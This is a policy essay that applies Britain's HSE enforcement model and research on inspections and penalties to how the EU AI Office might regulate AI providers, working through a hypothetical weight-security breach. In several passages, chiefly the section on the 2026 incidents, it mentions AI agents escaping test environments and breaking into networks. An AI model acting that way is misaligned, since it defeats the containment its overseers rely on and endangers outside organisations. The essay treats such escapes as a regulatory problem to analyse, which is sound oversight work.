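Two convictions from November 2026 resemble this example. Both companies admitted breaching Regulation 11 after unguarded machinery injured a worker's hand. Bed Down, which makes animal bedding, was fined £20,000. Duni Poppies, which makes napkins, was fined £80,000. HSE had already taken enforcement action over Duni Poppies' other machines in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021. The courts may have had other reasons for the difference in fines, such as the companies' size or the severity of the injuries. But four rounds of enforcement in 11 years did not get Duni Poppies to guard all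 its machines, so a tougher response after the third or fourth might well have been justified.

### The public interest

The last adjustment concerns effects beyond the company. The inspector asks whether the action:

- is in the public interest;
- protects vulnerable groups, such as children and patients;
- will lead to lasting compliance;
- will encourage or deter other duty holders;
- will bring the risk down to the benchmark;
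- has an acceptable effect on employees and others;
- meets the principles of the policy.

These considerations influence the decision but don't determine it. If strict enforcement over a nominal or moderate gap would close a workplace, the inspector can take the lost jobs into account, but risk still comes first. HSE also tells inspectors not to let public expectations decide a case, because the public won't know all the facts. HSE thinks a better test is whether the inspector could justify the decision at a public inquiry.

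Nothing about the workshop's case justifies leniency. The company can guard one lathe without closing, and a prosecution might persuade other workshops to check their own lathes. Finally, the inspector checks that the planned action tackles the most serious risks first, deals with their underlying causes and sets realistic deadlines. A reasonable outcome would be an immediate prohibition notice, an improvement notice giving the company six weeks to introduce guard checks, and a prosecution if the evidence is strong enough.

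An inspector who departs from the Model has to record why, and after an investigation a line manager also helps review the decision. The Model is useful even when the inspector disagrees with its result, because it gives the manager a specific judgement to question, such as why the inspector rated an accident as possible rather than probable.

### Major-hazard sites

HSE counts more than 1,600 major-hazard installations in Britain. Many are chemical works and fuel depots covered by the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which HSE enforces with the environmental regulators. Operators must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences.

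Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must also submit a safety report. In it, the operator must identify possible major accidents and show that its equipment, management and emergency plans are adequate. The operator must review the report at least every five years. The authorities examine the report and send the operator their conclusions, and a new site can't start operating until the operator has received them. Offshore oil and gas installations need a safety case that the regulator has accepted.

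HSE reports that it completed 158 of 186 safety report assessments (85%) on time in 2025/26. Its target was 75%, which is rather undemanding for work that can delay a new plant or leave a weakness undiscovered. Operators pay for this work by the hour.

These sites need more scrutiny in advance because a good accident record is weak evidence that the risk of a disaster is low. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a tank overflowed and the vapour exploded after a gauge stuck and a separate safety switch failed. The gauge had already stuck 14 times in about three and a half months. Anyone who judged the depot by its injury record during that period would have missed the problem.

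Enforcement is also less discretionary under COMAH. Ordinarily, an inspector may serve a prohibition notice when there is a risk of serious injury. COMAH requires the authorities to prohibit a site, or part of one, from operating if its measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient. The authorities still have to judge what counts as seriously deficient, but once they reach that conclusion, they can't just send a letter.

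The Model has another table for activities that depend on a licence, safety case or similar document. The inspector considers how far the operator has departed from the document and the risk gap this has created. If the operator has contravened the document and the gap is extreme or substantial, HSE can revoke or refuse permission, or issue a direction. If there is only an irregularity and the gap is nominal, a letter is enough.

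A missing safety report is an administrative failure under the Model, so the table alone would lead only to an improvement notice. But working without a required safety case is one of the policy's normal grounds for prosecution. An inspector who relied on the table alone could therefore be much too lenient, which the final check against the policy is meant to prevent.

### The latest figures and what HSE publishes

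In 2025/26 HSE issued more than 4,800 enforcement notices and completed 265 criminal prosecutions, which led to fines of over £34 million (Bridges, *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*). At its annual meeting in July 2026, HSE gave a slightly lower count of 250 prosecutions, with a conviction rate of 88% (Gordons, *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting*, 2026).

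In 2024/25, HSE reported 246 prosecutions, a 96% conviction rate and more than 4,400 notices, of which about 3,200 were improvement notices and 1,200 were prohibition notices. The lower conviction rate in 2025/26 could mean that HSE took on harder cases or prepared some of them less well. *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025) found that HSE's lawyers made strong decisions, although some confusion over roles remained after the legal team grew rapidly.

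Prosecution is therefore rare. HSE issued about 18 notices for every prosecution in 2025/26, and it had nearly 5,500 accident investigations due for completion that year. Prosecutions are also slow. The Bed Down case took two and a half years from the accident to the fine, and Wessex Water pleaded guilty almost six years after the explosion. HSE can wait that long for punishment because a prohibition notice can stop the danger on the first day.

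HSE publishes its notices and convictions in searchable registers, and its press releases name the company, the law it broke, the fine and the inspector. It doesn't routinely publish letters or verbal warnings. The registers don't always provide totals. When the MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how many notices in 2024/25 concerned work at height that endangered people other than employees, the minister replied with a link to the register of notices (UK Parliament's *Work at Height Regulations 2005* (2026)).

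### Whether proportionality has excused a decline

Critics argue that proportionality lets HSE justify less enforcement. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte made an early version of this argument in *Regulatory Surrender* (2010), which linked falling inspections and prosecutions to the political fashion for lighter, risk-based regulation.

More recent numbers partly support the critics. The British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* reported 361 prosecutions in 2018/19, 290 in 2021/22 and 216 in 2022/23. This is a fall of 40% in four years, although the article gave it as 67%. The latest figure is 265, a partial recovery, and the number of notices also rose in 2025/26.

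An estimated 688,000 workers suffered a non-fatal injury in 2025/26, about the same as the year before, and 126 died in accidents, compared with 128. These figures cover only the last two years, so they can't show whether workplaces became safer while prosecutions were falling, or whether weaker enforcement did any harm.

HSE says its approach to enforcement hasn't changed. When it rewrote its policy in 2015, it made its duty to consider economic growth more explicit, but the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update to the Enforcement Policy Statement* (2017) recorded that the changes did not alter how HSE enforces the law. HSE credits "proportionate enforcement", along with targeted regulation and guidance, for Britain's good safety record by international standards. It maintains in the policy that its principles allow effective enforcement "without stifling economic growth".

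This is a weak defence, because if the same policy was compatible with 361 prosecutions in one year and 216 four years later, it can't be used to show that either number was right. But the fact that the policy stayed the same also weakens the claim that it caused the decline. The pandemic disrupted inspections and courts, and HSE had lost much of its government funding during the 2010s. Its inspectors have also focused more on ill health. Nearly 80% of proactive inspections in 2025/26 covered subjects such as noise and dust, which may produce fewer prosecutions than unguarded machines or unsafe scaffolding.

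The difference between the Model and HSE's practice is more troubling. In 2024/25 inspectors served about 1,200 prohibition notices, many of which must have concerned obvious dangers and well-known rules. Under the Model, an extreme gap against such a rule normally points to prosecution, even if nobody has been hurt. Yet HSE completed only 246 prosecutions of any kind that year. The five prosecutions in its November 2026 press releases all followed an injury or a death. HSE may be more likely to publicise cases with victims, but the pattern suggests that actual harm matters more in practice than under the Model.

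HSE may have good reasons for this, since a prosecution takes up staff for years and a notice has often already removed the danger. It could test the critics' claim by showing how often inspectors choose milder action than the Model's initial expectation, and why. It already formally records a sample of its enforcement decisions for managers to review, so it has at least some of the evidence.

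## What studies show about advice, inspection and penalties

HSE writes letters and serves notices far more often than it prosecutes. The best-known argument for this approach is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They advise regulators to start with persuasion, escalate if it fails, ease off once the company complies, and keep a severe penalty in reserve throughout. They based this advice on game theory and on Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors and managers. Other researchers have tested parts of it, mostly by counting injuries in ordinary workplaces.

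### Persuasion first

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's options in a pyramid. In their example, persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up when a company keeps refusing to cooperate, so most cases should end near the bottom.

Persuasion comes first partly because it takes less time than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Persuasion also suits managers who want to obey the law. In nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who took expensive steps the rules required even though they ran almost no risk of punishment for refusing. Inspectors who treated these managers as cheats made them resentful and less willing to comply.

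But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The book cites a wartime American price-control official's estimate that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. This is one official's impression, but it shows why punishing a few companies might keep the rest obeying.

### Why repeated contact matters

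The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. His example, which Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce, is a factory that emits sulphur. The table gives the sulphur removed each year and the factory's annual cost.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency takes a hard line |
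|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A flexible agency overlooks technical breaches if the factory finds a cheaper way to cut pollution, while a hard-line agency insists on every rule. If the two sides meet only once, evading saves the factory $1 million whatever the agency does, and a hard line removes 25 more tons of pollution whatever the factory does. So the factory evades and the agency takes a hard line, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

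When an agency and a factory deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can make evasion unprofitable with a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which it starts out flexible and then copies the factory's previous move. A factory that evades once saves $1 million that year. The next year it faces a hard line even if it complies, and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading therefore loses money unless the factory gives next year's costs less than half the weight of this year's, for instance because it thinks it probably won't deal with the agency again.

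Leading AI providers can expect to deal with the AI Office for years, so this condition holds reasonably well. Two other assumptions are more doubtful. The first is that the agency finds out when a company evades the rules, but the AI Office often can't check a safety claim. The second is that the agency can tolerate the harm done the first time each cheating company evades. In Scholz's example, that harm is 50 tons of sulphur left unremoved, which is undesirable but not disastrous. If the first breach could let someone steal a dangerous model, the regulator has good reason to inspect before it trusts a company.

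### A threat the regulator would carry out

The top penalty has to be one the regulator might really use. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (Braithwaite, 1989) gives the example of a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would rarely accept that, so the station can ignore the threat. A range of smaller penalties gives the regulator one it can use for an ordinary breach.

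Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest that a more severe top penalty lets a regulator rely more on persuasion. The evidence for this is thin. Among 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. The data couldn't show whether these regulators were effective. A regulator may rarely use its powers because companies respect them and obey, or because it is afraid to use them, and the two cases look much alike from the outside.

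For the AI Office, withdrawing a model that millions of Europeans use at work would be nearly as drastic as shutting down a television station. Fines and restrictions on particular functions are more credible threats, although the Commission has not yet used either against a model provider. Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator could gain much authority from one famous victory over a powerful company, and that a public defeat could destroy it. This is a reason for the Commission to choose its first case for the strength of the evidence, even if another would attract more attention.

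### What an inspection achieves

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can mislead, because inspectors often go where accidents have happened. These workplaces are more dangerous to begin with, and their injuries may fall after a bad year even without an inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) largely avoided this problem by studying California, where the regulator chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. The study compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen, using records from 1996 to 2006.

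*Randomized Government Safety Inspections* found that after an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. It found no effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival. The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rates its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves.

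The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery, covering 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces outside construction. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Among workplaces that inspectors actually visited, each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries.

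The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The earlier estimate was lower, probably in large part because it did not account for the 24% of comparison workplaces that were inspected within the next three years anyway. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, which is good value on either estimate.

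The 2023 paper also found that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. Inspecting those where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well as inspecting those where it expected to prevent the most. This somewhat supports the idea that the AI Office should concentrate on the few most dangerous models, though the American regulator had years of injury records to help it choose.

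Reviews that combine many studies also find a benefit but disagree about its size. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The studies differed so much that this average means little, and the two most recent found a reduction of only 11%. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg and colleagues) put the long-term effect of enforcement at about 5%. Inspections seem to prevent injuries, but the better-designed studies suggest a reduction of less than 10%.

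### Whether the penalty matters

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) examined 43 studies of how governments enforce workplace safety. AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, summarises the result as strong evidence both that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties don't. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second is moderate at best.

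Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to penalties may come from finding a hazard and making the company remove it. An inspector who imposes a penalty has usually found something dangerous, and fixing it can prevent injuries, whereas a workplace that received no penalty may already have been safe.

Other evidence, however, suggests that penalties have some effect of their own. Schubert and colleagues report that in several studies high penalties, but not low ones, improved the results of inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* cites research on American environmental inspections in which a fine at one plant reduced violations across the state, while inspections without fines had no detectable effect. The other plants had not been inspected, so their managers most likely heard about the fine and expected the regulator to be tougher.

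Advice seems to help when inspectors combine it with enforcement. In two studies reviewed by Schubert and colleagues, companies adopted more safety measures when managers had a consultation after the inspection. In an American study of workplace deaths, inspections and advisory visits were associated with lower death rates, but higher average penalties were not.

*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned home-care services in 96 Norwegian municipalities to an inspection, an advice workshop or neither. Neither measure had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. However, 65% of those who answered the first survey dropped out, and the pandemic began within months of the visits. The trial is therefore weak evidence against both methods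 and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

For the AI Office, this research supports inspecting and requiring repairs more clearly than it supports large fines. It gives little support to relying on dialogue alone.

### Naming violators

From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to separate the effect of publicity from that of the penalty. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company penalized $41,000 was probably much like one penalized $39,000, but only the first appeared in a press release.

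After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His 2017 draft conservatively put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

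Publicity worked only where somebody could put pressure on the employer. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. Customers may matter too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

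AI developers already watch each other closely, so they would hear about a fine without a press release. Publicity might have more effect on their business customers, who could ask for better safeguards or change supplier, and on engineers deciding where to work. The Commission gives up this pressure when it keeps the names of companies and the details of breaches secret. But OSHA named companies after an inspector had found violations and set a penalty, so its experience supports publishing findings much more strongly than it supports naming every company that receives an information request.

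### Whether punishment makes companies hide problems

The main argument against strict enforcement is that companies will stop telling the regulator about their mistakes. Ayres and Braithwaite offer some evidence for this, reporting that friendly inspectors learned much more than those who behaved like tough law enforcers. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff. These are one fieldworker's observations, and he didn't measure how much the same people would have told a stricter inspector.

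The same passage contains an argument for punishment. Some people passed on information because they feared being punished themselves and thought that helping the inspector would protect them. They would not have had that reason to talk if the regulator had never punished anyone.

Injury records show that companies conceal or overlook problems. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, when OSHA uses injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect, it misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because of inaccurate reporting. This doesn't prove that firms report inaccurately because they fear penalties, since they may keep poor records or want lower insurance premiums.

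If inspections led companies to hide injuries, the studies of inspections would exaggerate their benefits. The California results are some evidence against this. Minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so concealment should remove mostly inexpensive claims from the records and raise the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost fell by about 18%, because total costs fell by more than the number of injuries did.

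A company's decision to report an incident depends partly on what it would risk by hiding it. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in five and the fine for hiding it were €100 million, a company thinking only of money would report whenever reporting cost less than €20 million. The AI Office can therefore encourage reporting both by making discovery more likely and by being more lenient with companies that report.

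American aviation uses a similar approach. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The risk of concealment therefore supports leniency for honest reports rather than leniency in general.

### Deepwater Horizon and regulatory capture

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the conditions that encourage cooperation may also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Cooperation grows most easily when a regulator oversees a few companies in one industry, the same officials keep meeting the same people, and many officials used to work in the industry. The AI Office is exposed to this risk because it deals with a small industry and needs staff with experience of it.

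US offshore drilling is a well-documented example. On 20 April 2010 a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated drilling safety and also collected the government's income from oil leases and royalties. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

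MMS's oversight didn't keep up with the growing risks as companies drilled in deeper water, according to the commission's findings in Grossman (2011). MMS left many critical decisions to the industry and had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The crew's misreading of that test was a major contributor to the blowout. The commission thought that years without a major accident had given both the industry and its regulator a false sense of security.

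The commission blamed companies and politicians as well as MMS. Its main conclusions, as listed in Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, included identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean and systematic failures in how they managed risk. The commission also criticised the politicians and companies that had resisted stricter rules and better funding for the regulator. After the disaster, the government split MMS so that separate agencies collected the money and regulated safety.

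Heavier fines would not have solved all of this, because MMS could hardly punish a company for mishandling a test that no rule required. MMS also needed better rules and more engineers who understood deepwater wells. The US Chemical Safety Board's report on offshore regulation, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), also called for more robust and proactive oversight. Macondo is a single case, so it can't show how often friendly regulators fail.

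Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering regulatory capture by involving an outside group, such as a trade union or environmental organisation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to sue or prosecute if the regulator did nothing. The AI Act gives outside groups none of these rights over model providers. Full access would be risky where documents describe how to steal or misuse a model, but a few vetted outsiders could review the Office's agreements with companies without publishing such details.

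### Common injuries and rare disasters

The National Academies, which also investigated Macondo, distinguish occupational safety, which concerns accidents to individual workers, such as falls, from system safety, which concerns failures that can kill many people and cause widespread damage. A good injury record is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, as it was at the Buncefield fuel depot. On the day Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident serious enough to keep anyone off work.

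Nearly all the studies of inspections and penalties measure occupational safety or compliance with the rules. Inspectors in these studies also mostly know what to look for. A missing machine guard, for example, is easy to see, and the company can buy one. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI model will stay inside its test environment. The AI Office therefore can't use the finding that inspections reduce injuries by a few per cent to estimate how much its own inspections would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

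A direct test of enforcement with AI companies would be nearly impossible. Suppose 20 developers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year under weak enforcement. Over ten years, one would expect two disasters, or one if strict enforcement halved the risk. But the chance of no disasters would be about 14% under weak enforcement and 37% under strict enforcement, so even a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence of which approach worked. Even the federal inspection trial, which had more than 13,000 workplaces with frequent injuries, produced an uncertain main result.

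The studies are more useful as evidence of how companies respond to a regulator. They suggest that companies correct faults after an inspection, that some pay attention when the regulator punishes others, and that publicity can influence them if customers or employees react to it. Large AI developers may behave differently because they are richer than most of the firms in these studies and may gain far more from releasing a model early.

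The AI Office could learn more from events that happen often enough to be counted, such as escapes from test environments, attempts to steal models, and safeguards that fail in outside tests. It could check whether these become rarer after an inspection or an order. But it would have to rely partly on the companies' own reports, and a rise in reported incidents might only mean that a company had become more honest.

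## Applying the Health and Safety Executive's method to an AI provider

HSE wrote its Enforcement Management Model for factories, building sites and chemical works, but few of its steps are specific to those workplaces. An inspector measures how far the risk exceeds what the law allows, considers how clear the broken standard was, and adjusts for the company's record and the public interest. An official can apply the same steps to an AI provider. The result depends heavily on how likely the official thinks the harm is, and that likelihood is hard to estimate for AI.

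### A provider that breaks its own security promises

Suppose a company has signed the whole Code of Practice. In the safety and security framework it sent to the AI Office, it promised to protect the weights of its most capable model in these ways:

- only 40 named employees can reach the weights;
- two people must approve any copy;
- hired attackers try to steal the weights every six months.

A whistleblower then tells the Office that 300 employees can reach the weights, that managers switched off the approval rule because it slowed experiments, and that the last test was 14 months ago. The company confirms all this in reply to an information request. As far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen the model.

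An HSE inspector would group the failings under one priority for action, the theft of the weights. Under the Model, inspectors measure the risk gap for each failing separately when deciding what a company must fix, but consider the failings' combined effect when deciding whether to prosecute. Several small failings could therefore each call for a mild correction but together justify a prosecution.

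The inspector first asks whether anything has to stop at once. A useful order would cut off the 260 people who shouldn't have access to the weights. Taking the model off the market wouldn't help, because the weights would stay on the same servers and all 300 people could still reach them. The closest EU power is the disputed power to order interim measures. The European Commission's procedural rules mention keeping a model off the market only as an example of such a measure, so the Commission could try to use the power to restrict access to the weights. It would have to show urgency and an apparent infringement, whereas an HSE inspector needs only a risk of serious injury.

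### Rating the risk of theft

The consequence is serious in HSE's sense because someone could credibly die. Someone who stole the model could remove its refusals and use it to attack a hospital's network or to help make a biological weapon. Either could harm many members of the public, so the inspector would use HSE's chart for multiple casualties.

The likelihood depends on whether the inspector rates the theft of the model or only a theft that leads to deaths. If the chance of theft is 10% a year and one theft in 20 leads to deaths, the chance of a theft that leads to deaths is 0.5% a year. An inspector might rate a theft as "possible" but a theft that leads to deaths as "remote". HSE's example of a crane supports rating the theft, because the inspector asks how likely the crane is to drop its load before asking whom the load might hit. Another reason to rate the theft is that it is the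 point at which the company loses control of the model.

Suppose first that theft is unlikely. The servers have no connection to the internet, and copying the weights takes days and sets off alarms. The inspector puts the chance of theft at 1% a year, compared with 0.5% if the company had kept its promises. Both count as remote, so there is no risk gap between the actual risk and the benchmark. On HSE's chart, the company meets the legal standard.

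Now suppose the servers are connected to the internet, one stolen password is enough to start a copy, and a criminal group has been trying to get in for months. The inspector rates the likelihood of theft as probable, while the benchmark likelihood is still remote. In HSE's lathe example, the gap between probable and nil is extreme. The gap here is slightly narrower because even the promised protections would leave some risk, so the inspector could reasonably rate it as either extreme or substantial.

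The inspector then looks for the standard. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't specify the measures. HSE has the same problem with lighting, where the law requires only "suitable and sufficient" light and industry guidance gives the figures. Its inspectors use the guidance in such cases, even though it has less authority than the law. For an AI provider, the equivalent is the Code, which best fits HSE's category of established standards, and the company's framework supplies the details.

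The late test belongs on HSE's scale for administrative duties, since a test finds weaknesses but doesn't itself stop a thief. A test that is eight months overdue would probably count as inadequate. This gives the following results:

| | Theft is unlikely | Theft is probable |
|---|---|---|
| Risk gap | None | Extreme or substantial |
| HSE's starting point on access to the weights | No action | Improvement notice; consider prosecution if the gap is extreme |
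| HSE's starting point on the late test | Letter | Letter |
| Nearest response under the AI Act | Dialogue or another information request | Binding commitment, or an order after an evaluation; possibly a fine |

The result for unlikely theft is too lenient, because HSE's scale is too coarse for rare disasters. Suppose that restricting access would cost the company €1 million a year in slower work and that a theft would do €1 billion of damage. Halving the annual chance of theft from 1% to 0.5% would then save an average of €5 million a year. British law would require this precaution, since its benefit is five times its cost, yet the chart shows no gap. A sensible inspector would go beyond the chart's result and write to the company about access as well as the late test.

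### The company's record and the public interest

The company answered truthfully and has no history of thefts, but managers switched off a safeguard to speed up experiments. HSE asks whether a duty holder deliberately avoided legal requirements for commercial gain, and gives the example of a builder who leaves scaffolding out of the price of work on a high roof. The managers' decision is much the same. It could lead to a prosecution as well as the improvement notice if theft is probable, and it is a reason not to reduce the letter to a verbal warning if theft is unlikely.

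The public interest supports the same conclusion, since restoring the safeguards would cost the company little and other developers would learn that the Office checks such promises. The Office should not announce the weakness until the company has fixed it, because an earlier announcement would help thieves.

### What the Commission could do

If theft is unlikely, the AI Office's usual approach is about right. It could ask the provider to set a date for the overdue test and shorten the access list, then check both a month later.

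If theft is probable, HSE could serve an improvement notice as soon as an inspector had found the breach. The Commission, by contrast, must evaluate the model before it can order better safeguards. An evaluation can include access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, so the Office's experts could probably examine the servers. A court is less certain to accept a simulated break-in to the company's network as an evaluation of the model.

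The quickest remedy is therefore a binding commitment. The company could promise to close the 260 accounts within two days, restore the approval rule within a week and complete an outside test within six weeks. If it refused, the Commission could start proceedings to fine it for breaching Article 55. The Commission could also use Article 53(3)'s duty to cooperate with it, which the Future of Life Institute describes as broad. The Commission can order compliance with Article 53 without an evaluation, so it could arguably order the company to open its security records. Access to the records would give the Office better information but wouldn't make the weights safer.

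HSE's inspectors base their initial response on the risk and the standard, before they consider the company's attitude. The European Commission prefers to start with dialogue and keep its formal powers in reserve, so the AI Office's response depends more on how the provider behaves in the dialogue. For a small gap, the two approaches produce much the same result. For a large gap, starting with dialogue is defensible only if it produces a result within days.

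### The 2026 incidents

HSE's method would also have justified firmer action over the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. Inspectors rate the harm that could have happened. An agent that can break into one organisation's network might break into a hospital's, so a death is a credible outcome. After several escapes in a few months, another was at least possible and arguably probable. A properly sealed test environment would make an escape very unlikely, so the gap between that level of risk and the actual one was substantial or extreme.

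The standard was less clear, because signatories to the Code commit to managing risks during development, but there is no settled technical standard for containing an agent that can find new security flaws. An inspector might well call the standard interpretative. Under the Model, the indicated response would then be an improvement notice if the gap was extreme and a letter if it was substantial. OpenAI's other incidents could have raised the response by one level. If either company had continued similar tests without fixing the cause, an inspector could also have prohibited those tests.

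In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", Cornelißen reports. By early December, the Commission had sent information requests and was preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report. In HSE's terms, this amounts to a public verbal warning and an investigation. That is milder than the Model's starting point, even if the gap is rated only substantial.

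Part of the difference comes from the law. The AI Act may not cover tests of unreleased models, while Britain's safety law has no similar exemption for research. HSE lists the release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory among the risks it regulates, and it can act before anything escapes. The Commission compares an escaped model to an escaped virus, but it may have to wait for an effect on the EU market before it can act.

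The Commission needed to carry out an evaluation before it could order improvements, but it had announced none, and the law doesn't explain why. HSE's method supports the Commission's decision not to rush to a fine, because the standard was unclear, but gives less support for waiting four months to require better containment.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

To measure a risk gap, an official needs to know how much risk the law accepts. HSE first published a framework for this, the Tolerability of Risk, in 1988. In the 2001 version, HSE proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. The EU has no such figure for AI.

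Borrowing HSE's figure would set a limit on risk, but the regulator would still have to estimate the risk itself. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and a 1% chance that the thief would then use it to kill 50 people. Multiplying the two gives one in 5,000, exactly HSE's limit, so any lapse that made theft more likely would put the company over it. But the 1% is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.01%, the risk would be a hundredth of the limit.

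The best available substitute is the provider's own commitments. The provider has already decided that they are feasible, and an official can check whether it kept them without first deciding how dangerous the model is. HSE does something similar at sites that need a safety case, where it uses the approved document as the benchmark. If the framework in the theft example were an approved document of this kind, the provider would have contravened it. HSE's starting point would be to amend the document if there was no risk gap. If the gap was substantial or extreme, HSE could revoke or refuse permission, or issue a direction.

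However, an AI provider writes its own framework and doesn't need the Office's approval. If the Office punishes companies for missing ambitious targets, they will set easier ones. The Office could reduce this problem by holding each company to the stricter of its own promise and the Code, and by asking companies to explain why whenever they weaken their frameworks. It should also treat a company that missed an ambitious target but still met the Code more gently than one that fell below the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code and has promised nothing would still have to meet Article 55, and the Office could compare its protections with those of similar developers.

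### Unclear standards and extreme harm

HSE's Model reduces the response when the standard is unclear. For AI, the newest dangers may therefore get the mildest response, because nobody has yet agreed how to control them. The reduced response may also give developers a reason to keep standards vague. They know more than anyone else about containing their models and will influence what the standards require.

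When the gap is extreme, this leniency mainly spares the company prosecution, which is often fair if nobody had published the standard it missed. A substantial gap is a harder case, because an unclear standard reduces the response from a notice to a letter. The AI Office could drop that reduction whenever many people might die. It could also refuse it to a company that had broken its own written promise, because that company can't say it didn't know what to do.

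The Office could also make the standards clearer by publishing examples. In its framework for writing guidance, HSE recommends stating, for example, that working right beside an unfenced excavation two metres deep creates a probable risk of serious injury. For AI, the Office might state that theft of a model's weights is probable if an employee acting alone can copy them from a server connected to the internet. The Scientific Panel could draft 20 such examples and revise them twice a year. Officials would still have to judge unusual cases, but two officials assessing the same server would be more likely to agree.

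### Disputed severity and likelihood

HSE accepts that even in ordinary industries, inspectors can't easily tie likelihood to accident rates. They rely on their knowledge of the trade, but regulators have much less experience of advanced AI to draw on. Experts disagree about whether a stolen model would help a terrorist much, and a regulator can't resolve that disagreement by visiting the company.

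The Office can reduce the disagreement by rating events that people can test. If hired attackers copy the weights in three of five attempts, it is hard to argue that theft is a remote possibility. The Office can also ask whether the disagreement affects the decision. Someone who thinks theft is unlikely and someone who thinks it is probable should both want the 260 accounts closed, because closing them costs so little. They need to agree on how likely theft is only for expensive measures, such as moving the model to a new data centre.

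HSE's severity categories are also too broad for AI. A single credible injury that needs immediate hospital treatment already counts as "serious", and the chart for multiple casualties doesn't distinguish a fire that kills 20 people from a pandemic. HSE deals with its worst hazards partly outside the Model, by requiring operators to show in advance that their sites are safe. The Act gives the AI Office no power to approve models before release, so the Office would need at least one more category for disasters on a national scale or larger.

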